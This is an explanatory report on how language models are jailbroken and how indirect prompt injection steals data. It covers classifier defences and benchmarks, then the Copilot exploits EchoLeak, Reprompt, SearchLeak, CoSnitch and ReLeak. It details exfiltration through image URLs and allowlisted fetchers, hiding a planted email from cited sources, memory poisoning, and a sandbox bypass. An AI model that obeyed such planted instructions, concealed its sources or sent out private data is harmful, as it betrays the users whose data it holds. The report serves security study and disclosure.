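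Anthropic cares about universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps, and a beginner needs reliable help with each. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model based on their most successful participant, who got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If an attacker has a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps, the chance of detailed help with all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Real steps are neither independent nor equally hard, so the calculation only illustrates how quickly gaps in the help add up.

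The marking was imperfect, as several of the best reports had reworded the questions until they were nearly innocent or had earned points through the length of their answers. One participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, but it worked because of a fault in how Anthropic had connected the system's parts. The system kept sending up to 128 tokens after the classifier had triggered a stop.

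The bigger problem was that this version refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable as a product. Anthropic then built a lighter version, aimed at chemical weapons, which raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. In an automated test with jailbreaks that were not used in training, the protected model blocked over 95% of attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. An attack counted as successful if the answer covered at least a quarter of the key points, including two harmful ones, and further model-based checks confirmed that it was not a refusal. These are good results, but the bounty participants had attacked only the first version, so the 2025 paper doesn't show that one system could both withstand months of human attacks and refuse few ordinary requests.

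Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, came much closer. Further testing had revealed two ways around the earlier design. Attackers could scatter fragments of a request through a long harmless text for the model to reassemble, or have the model answer in code words that a classifier could not interpret from the answer alone. Both methods made the model less useful. Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% under one attack of this type and to 49% under another. An attacker who gets past the safeguards this way may get worse answers, though how much worse varies widely.

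Anthropic first tried an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the question. This worked better but took 50% more compute to run. The next version used a lightweight classifier to screen every conversation and passed only the suspicious ones, about a tenth, to a more compute-intensive classifier. In the final version, the first check is a probe that reads the chatbot's internal activations as it writes. The chatbot computes these anyway, so the probe adds almost no compute. It can also use the chatbot's own processing of the conversation, which goes some way towards the parity between safeguard and model that Wei and colleagues had called for.

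Anthropic tested all four systems in bounties with eight target questions. A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it got a system to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| System | Computing cost, with the earlier design as 100 | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attempts | Share of ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, with separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
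| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The cost saving is large and fairly clear. Anthropic measured the refusal rate of 0.05%, or one request in 2,000, over a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The evidence that the final system is also the most secure is weaker. It had one high-risk jailbreak in 198,000 attempts. The two-stage system's rate would have produced one or two in that many attempts, and the earlier design's rate three or four, so the result is encouraging but could easily be luck.

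Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. Nobody in the bounty had found one for the two-stage system either, but Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts outside the bounty found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty measures only what its participants can do in the time they choose to spend. All the researchers on the paper worked for Anthropic, although government institutes and other outside groups also attacked versions of the system.

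### A broad test of ordinary content rules

Outside the weapons categories, the widest recent comparison is the benchmark by Maple and colleagues for MLCommons, a group that develops shared tests for AI. They sent each of 264 harmful requests in eleven categories, from violent crime to defamation, to eight open-weight models, first plainly and then wrapped in known jailbreaks. The eight include models related to the commercial products, such as Google's Gemma 4 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, but not ChatGPT, Copilot or Gemini. Every test used a single message, so the results don't cover gradual escalation.

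The jailbreaks raised the rate of unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65%. The rate rose most in the categories where it had been lowest. It went from 1.56% to 16.67% for violent crime and from 3.65% to 17.85% for indiscriminate weapons, but fell slightly for sexual content. A low rate of unsafe answers to plain questions is therefore poor evidence that a model will resist a jailbreak.

Role play and templates were still the most effective attacks more than three years after the first DAN prompt, producing unsafe answers 35.7% of the time. Requests that put the forbidden content into a structured format came next, at 32.8%. Encodings and small alterations to the text succeeded only 12% to 15% of the time. Developers may have fixed those weaknesses, but some of the models may have failed to decode the request.

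Three of the larger models, including Gemma 4, gave fewer unsafe answers to jailbreaks than to plain requests. They may have learned to recognise jailbreak prompts and refuse them whatever they ask, as GPT-3.5 apparently did in late 2023. The same result could also occur if the models misunderstood the requests or the judge made mistakes.

The benchmark's judge is a serious weakness. It was a group of language models that marked an answer as unsafe if it treated the harmful act as acceptable or gave specific help with it. Compared with human labels, the judge missed 16.4% of the unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. The second rate cannot hold across the whole benchmark, because the judge would then have marked at least 37.9% of all answers as unsafe, and it marked only 18.65%. The labelled answers were presumably harder to mark than most. Whatever the reason, nobody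 can use these error rates to correct the results, and it seems safer to rely on the large differences between categories than on the exact percentages.

Hong and colleagues compared 20 attacks on 11 models. When they gave the same judge identical answers but changed the description of the forbidden behaviour, the measured success rates changed. Success rates from different studies, including the ones in this section, therefore cannot be compared directly.

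### How much effort a jailbreak takes

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests companies' safeguards with its own experts. It had found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. For some models and subjects, however, jailbreaks had come to take much longer to find. The expert time needed to find one for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart.

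Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, reports a similar change, from roughly ten minutes to seven hours. He attributes it to deliberate investment in safeguards, because more capable models were hardly any better at resisting jailbreaks, with capability accounting for about 10% of the variation. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

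The improvement is also narrow. For one model, Davies reports that a jailbreak took about five hours for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful content. He uses this to explain why a company often publishes a system card, the safety document that accompanies a new model, that makes the model look very robust, and then people post its offensive answers online within a day or so. Both can be accurate, because the system card may describe the subjects the company has worked on most, while the posts come from the rest. Someone like Ana, who wants song lyrics, faces the weaker protection that took about ten minutes to bypass.

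Seven hours of expert work is a real obstacle for an amateur but less of one for a determined group, and software can do some of that work. In February 2026, AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Account enforcement may matter more as such tools spread, because many failed attempts by an automated search are easier to notice than a few by a person.

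*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) reports a July 2026 test that estimated how much money an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI, a non-profit, broke known jailbreaks into their component techniques, used software to recombine them, and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four leading models. The prompts covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons and cyberattacks. A jailbreak counted as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one of these fields. The estimate assumes that the attacker has the same software.

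Finding an attack that worked in every field cost $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5, and finding one that worked just for cyberattacks cost $24. Jailbreaking Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. The testers found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimate that finding one by this method would cost more than $14,000. Some of the successful attacks on the weaker models used techniques that anyone could find in public forums and code repositories in about fifteen minutes.

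These prices are for an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, adding expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. FAR.AI also held back some attacks, and it warns that finding no universal jailbreak in a model during the test does not certify the model as secure. It had previously attacked versions of Anthropic's classifiers, so it knew one of the four companies' defences better than an ordinary outsider. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind objected that the results were not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety and security.

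All four companies have announced newer models since this ranking was made. The ranking also leaves out Microsoft Copilot. Microsoft adds its own filters to the models it uses, so a result for an OpenAI model is only a rough guide to how Copilot would do. Still, details of the test can't explain a more than hundredfold difference between leading models on the subjects their makers consider most dangerous. FAR.AI found that every weakness involved a known type of attack that at least one other company already had a working defence against.

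## How does text in an email or document take control of an assistant?

Someone who plants an instruction in an email usually cannot see what the assistant does with it, and so cannot reword it after each answer as someone jailbreaking a chatbot can. The instruction also has to get through several stages before it has any effect.

Suppose a stranger wants to know the discount that Ana's furniture company gives its largest customer. The figure is in a shared price file that Ana has permission to open. The stranger has no account at the company and cannot type anything into its assistant, but can send Ana an email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes a real attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that started from the same position. The security company Aim demonstrated the attack, and Microsoft has since fixed the vulnerability.

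### The email arrives

A stranger writes a long message that looks like a guide to office procedures, with sections on expenses, holidays, deliveries and a dozen other subjects. Every section asks the assistant to put the company's largest current discount into the web address of an image, and words this same request as an office formality.

The attack can continue only if the mail system delivers the message and Ana does not delete it. She does not have to open it. Mail filters check mainly for infected attachments, forged senders and links to known fraudulent sites, and a plain-text message may have none of these.

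Attackers can also reach an assistant without using email. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) describes attackers who submit a product review or a support ticket, which the company then adds to the documents its chatbot searches. One such document can affect every user whose question causes the chatbot to retrieve it.

### Retrieval selects a passage

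Next, the assistant has to select the stranger's message from everything it can read. If Ana asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the assistant will include the message automatically. If she asks a question, it may select her other mail or the company's files instead.

Many applications run this competition with an embedding model, which turns a piece of text into a list of numbers called a vector. Texts on similar subjects get vectors that point in similar directions. The application computes a vector for the question, compares it with the stored vector of every passage, and adds the closest few passages to the context. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

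*similarity = (u · v) ÷ (length of u × length of v)*

Here u and v are the two vectors, and u · v means multiplying them number by number and adding up the results. The similarity lies between −1 and 1. For example, if a question's vector is (3, 4) and a passage's is (4, 3), their similarity is 24 ÷ 25, or 0.96. A passage at (4, −3) would have a similarity of 0 to the same question. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers.

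A short email gets one vector, so only questions close to its one subject will bring it up. Applications usually cut a long document into chunks and give each chunk its own vector. The stranger's guide therefore enters the competition many times, on a different subject each time, and every chunk carries the instruction. Suppose Ana asks how to claim back a train fare, and the application keeps the three closest passages:

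| Passage | Similarity to Ana's question (invented) |
|---|---|
| Company handbook, travel expenses | 0.84 |
| Stranger's guide, part on expenses | 0.79 |
| Colleague's email about a train booking | 0.71 |
| Finance department's newsletter | 0.58 |
| Stranger's guide, part on holidays | 0.35 |
| Stranger's guide, part on deliveries | 0.22 |

The part of the stranger's text about expenses enters the assistant's context, and the part about holidays may do so when Ana plans her summer. If the stranger had written only about deliveries, the attack would have ended here.

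*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), by Aim's own research team, reports that Copilot retrieved an email built this way when users asked about various topics. Ravia did not know whether Copilot's search uses vectors, and he gives no success rates.

Retrieval can stop a careless attacker, although it isn't designed as a safeguard. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, added one hostile text at a time to 11 standard document collections and checked whether it reached the top five results for ordinary questions. A bare command never did. When they tuned the text to a particular question, it reached the top five nearly every time in most of the collections, including some with millions of documents. The bare command had nothing to do with the questions, so its failure is little evidence that an email discussing expenses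 would also fail. To tune the text, an attacker had to guess the question and have access to the embedding model, and the result often worked less well against a different model. Tuned text also failed more often where many genuine documents closely matched the question, so a good company handbook gives Ana a little protection.

### The model treats the request as part of the task

Before the application pastes the stranger's passage into the context, an injection classifier may check it. If the classifier lets it through, the attack succeeds only if the model acts on the request in the passage rather than just reporting it.

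Classifiers are best at catching text that looks like an attack, such as a command to an AI system to disregard its instructions. According to Ravia, the EchoLeak email got past Microsoft's classifier because it never mentioned AI and addressed its instructions to the human recipient. Office mail is full of instructions to the recipient. If the company's real travel agent asked staff to quote a reference number on every claim, Ana would want the assistant to include it. The stranger's request can have the same form, tone and vocabulary, so a classifier has little basis for telling the two apart.

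Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, tested how much a classifier can tell from wording alone. They generated 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in a single clause. In one version, the sender claimed that company policy or an earlier agreement had already authorised the assistant to act. The other contained an ordinary request, sometimes with a remark that an automatic reply would be fine. They ran two of Meta's classifiers, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, on every email. When comparing a random email of each kind, Prompt Guard gave the one claiming authority the higher risk score 43% of the time and Prompt Guard 2 did so 59% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

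This was a severe test because both versions could invite the assistant to reply, which makes them harder to tell apart than a typical attack and a typical email. The classifiers also did not have the user's request, and nobody could decide whether a reply was appropriate without it. But a classifier that scans incoming mail does not have the request either. In the researchers' example, an email states that the head of department has approved a travel refund, and whether the assistant should act on the email depends on whether that is true. An assistant that ignores all such statements will also ignore genuine approvals.

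A model may misjudge the user's request even with that request in its context. When the user had asked only for a summary, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B still sent a reply in 54% of cases where the email falsely claimed authority and 50% of cases where it did not. The false claim made little difference, and the larger problem was that the model treated a request to read mail as permission to answer it.

### The assistant reads private data

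The stranger's instruction refers to a discount the stranger has never seen, so the model must find it. The figure may already be in the context, because Ana asked about prices earlier in the conversation or because retrieval brought in the price file. Otherwise, the assistant has to search for it.

The check at this stage is the permission system, which keeps the assistant out of files that Ana is not allowed to open. It does not protect the price file, because Ana can open that file and the assistant works with her permissions. Tighter permissions would limit the loss by giving the assistant access to fewer files. Ravia says that in EchoLeak the attacker could obtain anything in Copilot's context, including the chat history and any files that Copilot had retrieved.

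### The answer carries the data out

If the assistant writes the discount into an answer, only Ana can read it, so the stranger needs another way to get it. Some assistants cannot send email by themselves (Reddy and Gujral note that Copilot could not), but a web address can carry the discount instead. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a browser opening an address sends the full address to the website, and that websites commonly log it. If the model adds the discount to the end of an address on the stranger's site, the discount will appear in the stranger's log once a browser opens that address.

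If the answer contains a link, Ana would have to click it, so this is a one-click attack. If it contains an image, her browser requests the image's address as soon as it displays the answer, so the attack is zero-click. A chatbot that posts in Slack or Discord could also leak data without anyone clicking, because these services fetch any address posted in a conversation to show a preview (Willison, 2024, *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*).

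The application can remove external links and images before it displays the answer. This works only if the filter recognises every way of writing them. Chatbots format answers in Markdown, a simple notation that allows several ways to write the same link. Copilot's filter removed the usual form but missed a less common one. It had the same gap for images.

Another check is the content security policy, a set of rules that a website sends to the browser along with the page, including a list of domains from which the page may load images. If the stranger's domain is not on this allowlist, the browser will not request the image, regardless of the email's wording, so the check does not depend on reading the answer correctly. Safeguards that apply a fixed rule like this are called deterministic. Microsoft (2025) includes deterministic blocking of known exfiltration methods among its defences against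 indirect injection.

However, the policy controls only which servers the browser contacts. The stranger can still get the discount without breaking the policy if the allowlist includes a service that makes previews of other web pages. A browser requests a preview by sending the service the address of the page. The stranger gets the model to write an image address on the preview service, with the stranger's own address, including the discount, as the page to preview. Because the preview service is on the allowlist, the browser sends the request. The service then fetches the stranger's address from its own server, where the browser's policy does not apply, and the discount is recorded in the stranger's log. Ravia found a service that would do this on one of the roughly 30 domains from which Copilot's page could load images.

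Redirects can defeat an allowlist too, if the check covers only the first address. The security company Tenable reports that ChatGPT's link check always accepted addresses on Bing, although links in Bing's search results forward visitors to other sites. AINews reports that OpenAI considers lists of safe sites insufficient for this reason. OpenAI describes a different check, Safe Url, which is meant to detect when information from the conversation is about to go to a third party. When it detects this, it either blocks the request or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation.

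### Multiplying the stages

Suppose the stranger's email has a 0.5 chance of retrieval and a 0.2 chance of passing the classifier. The chance that the model obeys and finds the discount is 0.3, and the chance that the output checks leave an exit open is 0.5. All four numbers are invented. The chance that the whole attack succeeds is then:

0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.015

Multiplying the rates at which attacks get through each stage gives a success rate of 1.5% per attempt, even though no single stage stops more than 80% of attacks. That result is correct only if each stage's rate holds for the messages that got through the earlier stages. A company that measures its safeguards separately and multiplies the results is assuming independence, meaning that a message that passes one check is neither more nor less likely to pass the next.

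An attacker who adjusts the message to all four stages breaks this assumption. The 0.2 for the classifier is an average over many messages, some of which would nearly always pass and most of which would nearly always fail. Once the stranger finds a wording that passes, they can keep using it, which raises the chance at that stage almost to 1 and the chance of overall success to 7.5%. Similarly, the 0.5 for the output checks may mean that half of the exits in a test were open, and the stranger can keep using an open exit until somebody closes it. If the stranger's adjustments raise the four chances to 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 (also invented), the attack succeeds 58% of the time. The attacker's skill also links the stages, because a message that has passed one difficult check probably came from someone who prepared for the others.

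*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest in which participants emailed a simulated assistant to try to make it send a message that its user had not asked for, with a recipient and content set by the organisers. Participants knew how the defences worked and learned which stages each attempt had passed, information that a real attacker usually lacks. The first round drew about 371,000 submissions. The assistant retrieved 362,000 of them, though on two of the four levels it always included the attacker's email. The defences failed to detect 180,000. Of these, 7,200 made the assistant use its email tool, and 3,000, less than 1% of all submissions, also produced the right recipient and content.

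In the contest, evading detection and triggering the tool were clearly not independent. The assistant used the tool in response to 19% of the submissions that the defences detected, but only 4% of those they missed, probably because blunt instructions worked better on the model and were also easier to spot. If the two stages had been independent, the undetected submissions would have triggered the tool nearly three times as often. Multiplying the two rates therefore overstates the danger from a single submission.

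Persistent teams seem to beat combined defences more often than the success rates against each defence would suggest. On the level where participants had to steal a figure from another email, four defences were used separately to protect GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and between 32% and 60% of the teams that tried eventually beat each one. Multiplying the four rates gives about 4%, but 17% of the teams that faced all the defences together succeeded. The comparison is loose because different teams attempted each version, and the strongest may have been more willing to try the hardest one. Combining defences still helped, and in a second round with improved defences, nobody beat the full set on that model.

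### Three descriptions of the flaw

*The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 article by the programmer Norm Hardy, gives the oldest description of the problem. It concerns a company that sold computer time. The company's compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where it recorded statistics and where the company also kept its billing file. A user ran the compiler and gave the billing file's name as the destination for some output. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there, and the output replaced the billing records. The compiler had authority from both the company and the user, but no way to specify which it was using. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants access to it, so that a program uses the user's authority only for the user's files.

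Ana's assistant is a confused deputy because it uses her access to the price file on behalf of the stranger. The permission system did not help because it correctly established that Ana could read the file. *Silent Egress* (2026) adds that Hardy's compiler mixed up whose authority it was using, while a language model's confusion is about what its user intended. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy but that language models are "inherently confusable". He recommends limiting what a confused model can do, and passes on the rule that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. Under this rule, the assistant could not have opened the price file in response to the stranger's email, but it also could not have used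 company files to answer a genuine supplier's question.

Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that an attacker can steal data if an assistant has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. Ana's mailbox alone supplies the first two. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft, so someone deciding what to connect to an assistant does not have to predict how an attack will be worded. Willison notes that vendors usually fix reported cases by blocking the way to send data out. His description covers only theft; the supplier who got an assistant to praise its chairs needed neither private data nor outside communication.

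Aim Labs, the research team that discovered EchoLeak, proposed the term "LLM scope violation". Ravia defines it as instructions from an untrusted source making the model use trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. In Ana's case, the violation occurs when an external email directs the model to an internal price file. The term is narrower than the other descriptions, and Ravia hopes it will give developers something specific to detect. He compares it to the stack overflow, a type of memory error for which engineers developed a dedicated defence once they had distinguished it from related errors. Aim also sold a product that it said could detect scope violations, so it had a commercial reason to promote the term.

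In a post with the same title as Ravia's, Willison replied that the pattern was not new and did not need a name, because models have never been able to take account of where their tokens came from. The term identifies the step at which the stranger's email becomes a theft, but a detector would still have to distinguish that step from ordinary requests. For example, a courier's email asking for the number on Ana's latest order is also outside text that directs the assistant to internal data, and Ana may well want the assistant to answer it.

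## How did researchers repeatedly extract data through Microsoft Copilot?

Microsoft uses the name Copilot for several products, and researchers have repeatedly extracted data through two of them. Organisations buy Microsoft 365 Copilot for their staff. It searches an employee's mail, files, calendar and Teams chats, and outsiders can't log in to it. Copilot Personal, the consumer chatbot, stores facts about its user and, with permission, connects to services such as Gmail and Google Drive.

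Two research groups published the five best-known attacks between June 2025 and December 2026. Aim Labs found EchoLeak, then found ReLeak under the name Cato AI Labs after Cato Networks bought its parent company, Aim Security, in September 2025. The data-security company Varonis found Reprompt, SearchLeak and CoSnitch. Cato and Varonis both sell products meant to protect AI assistants, so they have a reason to make the flaws sound serious. But Microsoft fixed all five flaws and gave several of them high severity scores itself.

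### EchoLeak

The stranger's email to Ana in the last section followed the design of EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Ravia describes how Aim Labs built it in stages, each requiring less from the victim. The first version put the stolen data in a link, which the employee had to click. The second used an image that loaded through SharePoint, Microsoft's service for shared company sites, but it worked only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. The third used a preview function the researchers found in Teams, which would fetch any outside address without an invitation. The employee then only had to ask Copilot a question that caused it to retrieve the email.

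In the email, the researchers asked for the most sensitive item in the context, so the model chose the data and they didn't have to specify a file or a figure. They also told the reader never to refer to the email, supposedly for compliance reasons, and Copilot left it out of the sources it listed. An employee who checked those sources would have found nothing suspicious.

Aim Labs also looked for a subtler way to get the email retrieved. In a test with one of OpenAI's embedding models, adding random characters to a text reduced its similarity to the original to as little as 0.7, lower than the similarity between the phrases "Greeting card messages" and "Exploring philosophy of science". A language model can often still read text with such errors, so an attacker could in theory misspell one instruction in different ways to get it retrieved for questions on many subjects. The researchers did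 not know which embedding model Copilot used and so could not tune the errors to it. They instead used the long office guide, which worked.

Aim found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft that month, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). A minor news page, techwormom.pages.dev, dates the fix to May. Aim published its account on 11 June, when Microsoft told Fortune (2025) that it had already fixed the problem. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw as critical, with a score of 9.3 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which reflects how easily an attacker can use a flaw and how much damage it can do. exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of Microsoft's advisory, records no exploitation and describes the flaw as "fully mitigated", with no action needed from customers.

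Ravia calls EchoLeak the first zero-click attack on a widely used AI product that did not depend on specific user behaviour. Willison considered it an extended version of an attack already demonstrated on a dozen products. These views are compatible. Attackers had hidden data in web addresses before, but Ravia says earlier demonstrations either needed the user to direct the chatbot to a hostile page or could extract only limited kinds of data.

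### Reprompt and prompts carried in a link

Varonis' first attack needed one click but no planted email. A web address can carry information for the site it opens, such as the search terms usually contained in a link to a page of search results. Copilot accepts prompts this way, so a bookmark or another program can open a chat with the question already in the box. Other researchers had previously examined the same feature in ChatGPT and the AI search engine Perplexity.

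If the site also submits the prompt without waiting for the user to press Enter, anyone who can get a person to click a link can send the assistant a request in that person's name. The link leads to a genuine Microsoft site, so checking the domain doesn't reveal the attack, and the victim is usually already logged in.

According to *Reprompt* (Taler, 2026), Copilot Personal had two safeguards against sending data out through a web address. It usually refused to open an address without a good reason, and it could remove sensitive information from the address before opening it. Taler bypassed the first safeguard by disguising the request as a small puzzle. The second applied only to the first web request, so he told Copilot to do everything twice and compare the results. In his test, Copilot removed a secret phrase from the address on the first attempt but sent it on the second. He suspects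 that Microsoft limited the check to keep Copilot fast.

After that, the attacker could adapt the questions to Copilot's answers. Copilot opened a page on the attacker's server that contained the next instruction. In Taler's example, the attacker used the prompt in the link to request the user's name, and successive pages to request the user's time, their location, everything Copilot had learned about them and a summary of their last conversation. The exchange continued even if the victim closed the tab. Inspecting the link would have revealed little about what the attacker wanted, since the later instructions were on the server.

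The attacker could get only what Copilot Personal could reach, so Taler's claim that the technique allowed an attacker to take an unlimited amount of data of any type seems too strong. Varonis reported the flaw in August 2025, and Microsoft fixed it in January 2026, according to The Next Web. Taler gives no severity score and doesn't discuss whether anyone had used the attack. The Hacker News' *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) reports that the attack did not affect Microsoft 365 Copilot customers.

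### Is a prompt in a link direct or indirect?

Suppose Ana's AI assistant at work accepts prompts from links. A stranger sends her a link containing a prompt to find the company's largest discount. When Ana clicks the link, the assistant receives the stranger's prompt as if she had typed it.

Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) calls an injection direct when the attacker controls the input field. Here the text arrives through that field, but the stranger wrote it and Ana is harmed, as in an indirect injection. A news article about SearchLeak, reposted by SoylentNews, calls the technique a close relative of prompt injection without classifying it as direct or indirect. Varonis calls the technique parameter-to-prompt injection, after the part of the address that holds the prompt.

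Calling this attack direct can hide the fact that the user is the victim, while calling it indirect can suggest the wrong defence. A classifier that screens incoming mail and web pages may never check the link's text, because the application treats that text as the user's request. Better role separation would not help either, because even a model that always ranked the user above an email would follow the attacker's instructions, which are labelled as the user's.

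However, developers can fix this problem with ordinary software, but they can't fix the problem of instructions in an email that way. The site can put the prompt in the box and wait for the user to send it. Some people will press Enter without reading a long prompt, but they have a chance to notice it. Developers can also treat the text as untrusted and prevent it from starting a search of private data.

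Reprompt used both direct and indirect injection. The link delivered the first instruction as if the user had typed it. The later instructions came from web pages that Copilot read, so they were indirect injections in the usual sense.

### SearchLeak

Five months after Reprompt, Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) showed that a prompt in a link could reach company data too. The attack targeted the search page of Microsoft 365 Copilot, where employees look for mail, meetings and files. The page was supposed to accept search terms from a link, but Copilot also followed instructions in those terms. This surprised the researchers, who had expected the business product to have stronger safeguards.

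The link contained instructions for Copilot to find an email and put its title into the address of an image. Microsoft wrapped answers that contained an image or other web-page code in a code block, which makes a browser display the code as text instead of running it. But it added the code block only when the answer was complete. Like most chatbots, Copilot displays an answer while writing it, so the browser processed the image code as soon as it appeared and requested the image before the code block was added. Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which of two events happens first.

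The browser's allowlist still blocked image requests to the attacker's own site, but it permitted requests to Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Bing's image search lets people supply the address of a picture, and Bing's servers then fetch the picture to analyse it. The attacker's link made Copilot supply an address on the attacker's server that contained the email title. The browser contacted only Bing, but Bing's servers then requested that address, which sent the title to the attacker.

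The published example extracted only one email's subject line, which can be enough to do damage because some services put login codes there. Varonis also lists salary files, acquisition plans and meeting notes as possible losses. Copilot can search these with an employee's permissions, but the researchers did not report taking them.

SearchLeak needed all three flaws. If the page had not run the prompt, the attacker could not have put an image in the answer. If Microsoft had wrapped the answer before displaying it, the browser would not have requested the image. If Bing had not fetched outside addresses, the title would have reached only Microsoft. Varonis therefore recommended making output safe before the browser displays it and reviewing every allowed domain that fetches addresses for its users.

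Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), published on 4 June, describes the flaw as command injection. Varonis reported on 15 June that Microsoft had rated the flaw critical. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026) gives Microsoft's CVSS score as 6.5, or medium, which takes into account that the victim had to click. Both ratings can be correct because Microsoft uses its own severity scale alongside CVSS. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click*, a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, states that Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers and that there were no reports of active exploitation. Varonis does not say when it reported SearchLeak.

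### CoSnitch

Varonis had found another attack on Copilot Personal, CoSnitch, before it published Reprompt. It reported CoSnitch to Microsoft in December 2025, but Microsoft did not release the fixes until 18 August 2026.

The researchers asked Copilot how a link could run a prompt without the user's help, and Copilot replied that a link couldn't do this. They then asked about each reason it gave, wording the questions as natural follow-ups. In its answers, Copilot mentioned an undocumented setting that had once made prompts run automatically and described the protections that had supposedly disabled it. The researchers added the setting to a link, and the prompt ran as soon as the page opened.

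Varonis calls this "meta-hacking" and presents it as a new way to find flaws. It may be useful, but a chatbot's account of its own design is not reliable evidence. The setting Copilot described did exist, but Copilot was wrong about whether it still worked, which the researchers found out only by trying it.

The two reports also disagree about how prompts in links worked. Taler writes that Copilot ran a prompt in a link immediately. According to the CoSnitch report, the prompt only filled in the box unless the link also contained the undocumented setting. Microsoft may have changed this behaviour between August and December 2025, while it was working on Reprompt, though Varonis does not explain the difference. If so, the change stopped Copilot from immediately running prompts in ordinary links, but the older method using the undocumented setting still worked.

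Once the prompt ran, Copilot could search any service that the victim had connected. In one test it retrieved an email containing a plain-text password. The attack encoded the password to make it harder for a filter to recognise, then added the result to a web address and asked Copilot to summarise the page there. When Copilot opened the page, it sent the data to the attacker's server. Reprompt had sent data out in the same way.

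CoSnitch also included an attack on Copilot's memory that did not need the special link. The researchers published a web page with hidden instructions, then asked Copilot to summarise it. Copilot produced a normal summary but also saved the attacker's text as a memory, which would influence later conversations until the user deleted it. In one example, a saved memory made Copilot describe a known software vulnerability as harmless. The attack could cause harm without sending data out, so blocking every route for data to leave would not have prevented it.

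TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reports a severity score of 8.8 (high). Varonis saw no evidence that anyone had used the attack. Its report refers repeatedly to data from "enterprises", but the United Nations University also identifies the affected product as Copilot Personal. A company could still lose data if an employee had connected a work account to Copilot Personal.

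### ReLeak

In December 2026, the team that discovered EchoLeak announced three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot in *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026). Each attack began with an email. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Cato used AI agents to write and test the malicious prompts.

The employee again did not need to open the email. Copilot found it while handling a normal request and followed the planted instructions. Microsoft's injection classifier stopped none of the three attacks. According to Cato's report, quoted in TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026), Copilot refused a direct instruction but followed one "presented as a routine business requirement". Copilot did not ask the employee for approval before sending the data.

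The attacks differed in how the data got out:

- In the first, Copilot put the data into the address of an image in its answer. The browser loaded the image through Bing, and Bing contacted the attacker's server.
- In the second, Copilot created a file containing a link with the data in it. This worked with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. A Microsoft service that inspects saved files then opened the link. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* adds that this could happen after the chat had ended.
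- The third used Copilot's code interpreter, which runs small programs, for example to analyse a spreadsheet. It runs them in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate them from everything else. A program written on the attacker's instructions sent the data straight to an outside server.

Microsoft's documentation stated that the sandbox blocked outgoing traffic, according to Punto Informatico, but TechRadar reports that it did not. Settings inside the sandbox told programs to send their traffic through an intermediary, but Copilot could remove those settings and connect directly, so they gave little protection against hostile code.

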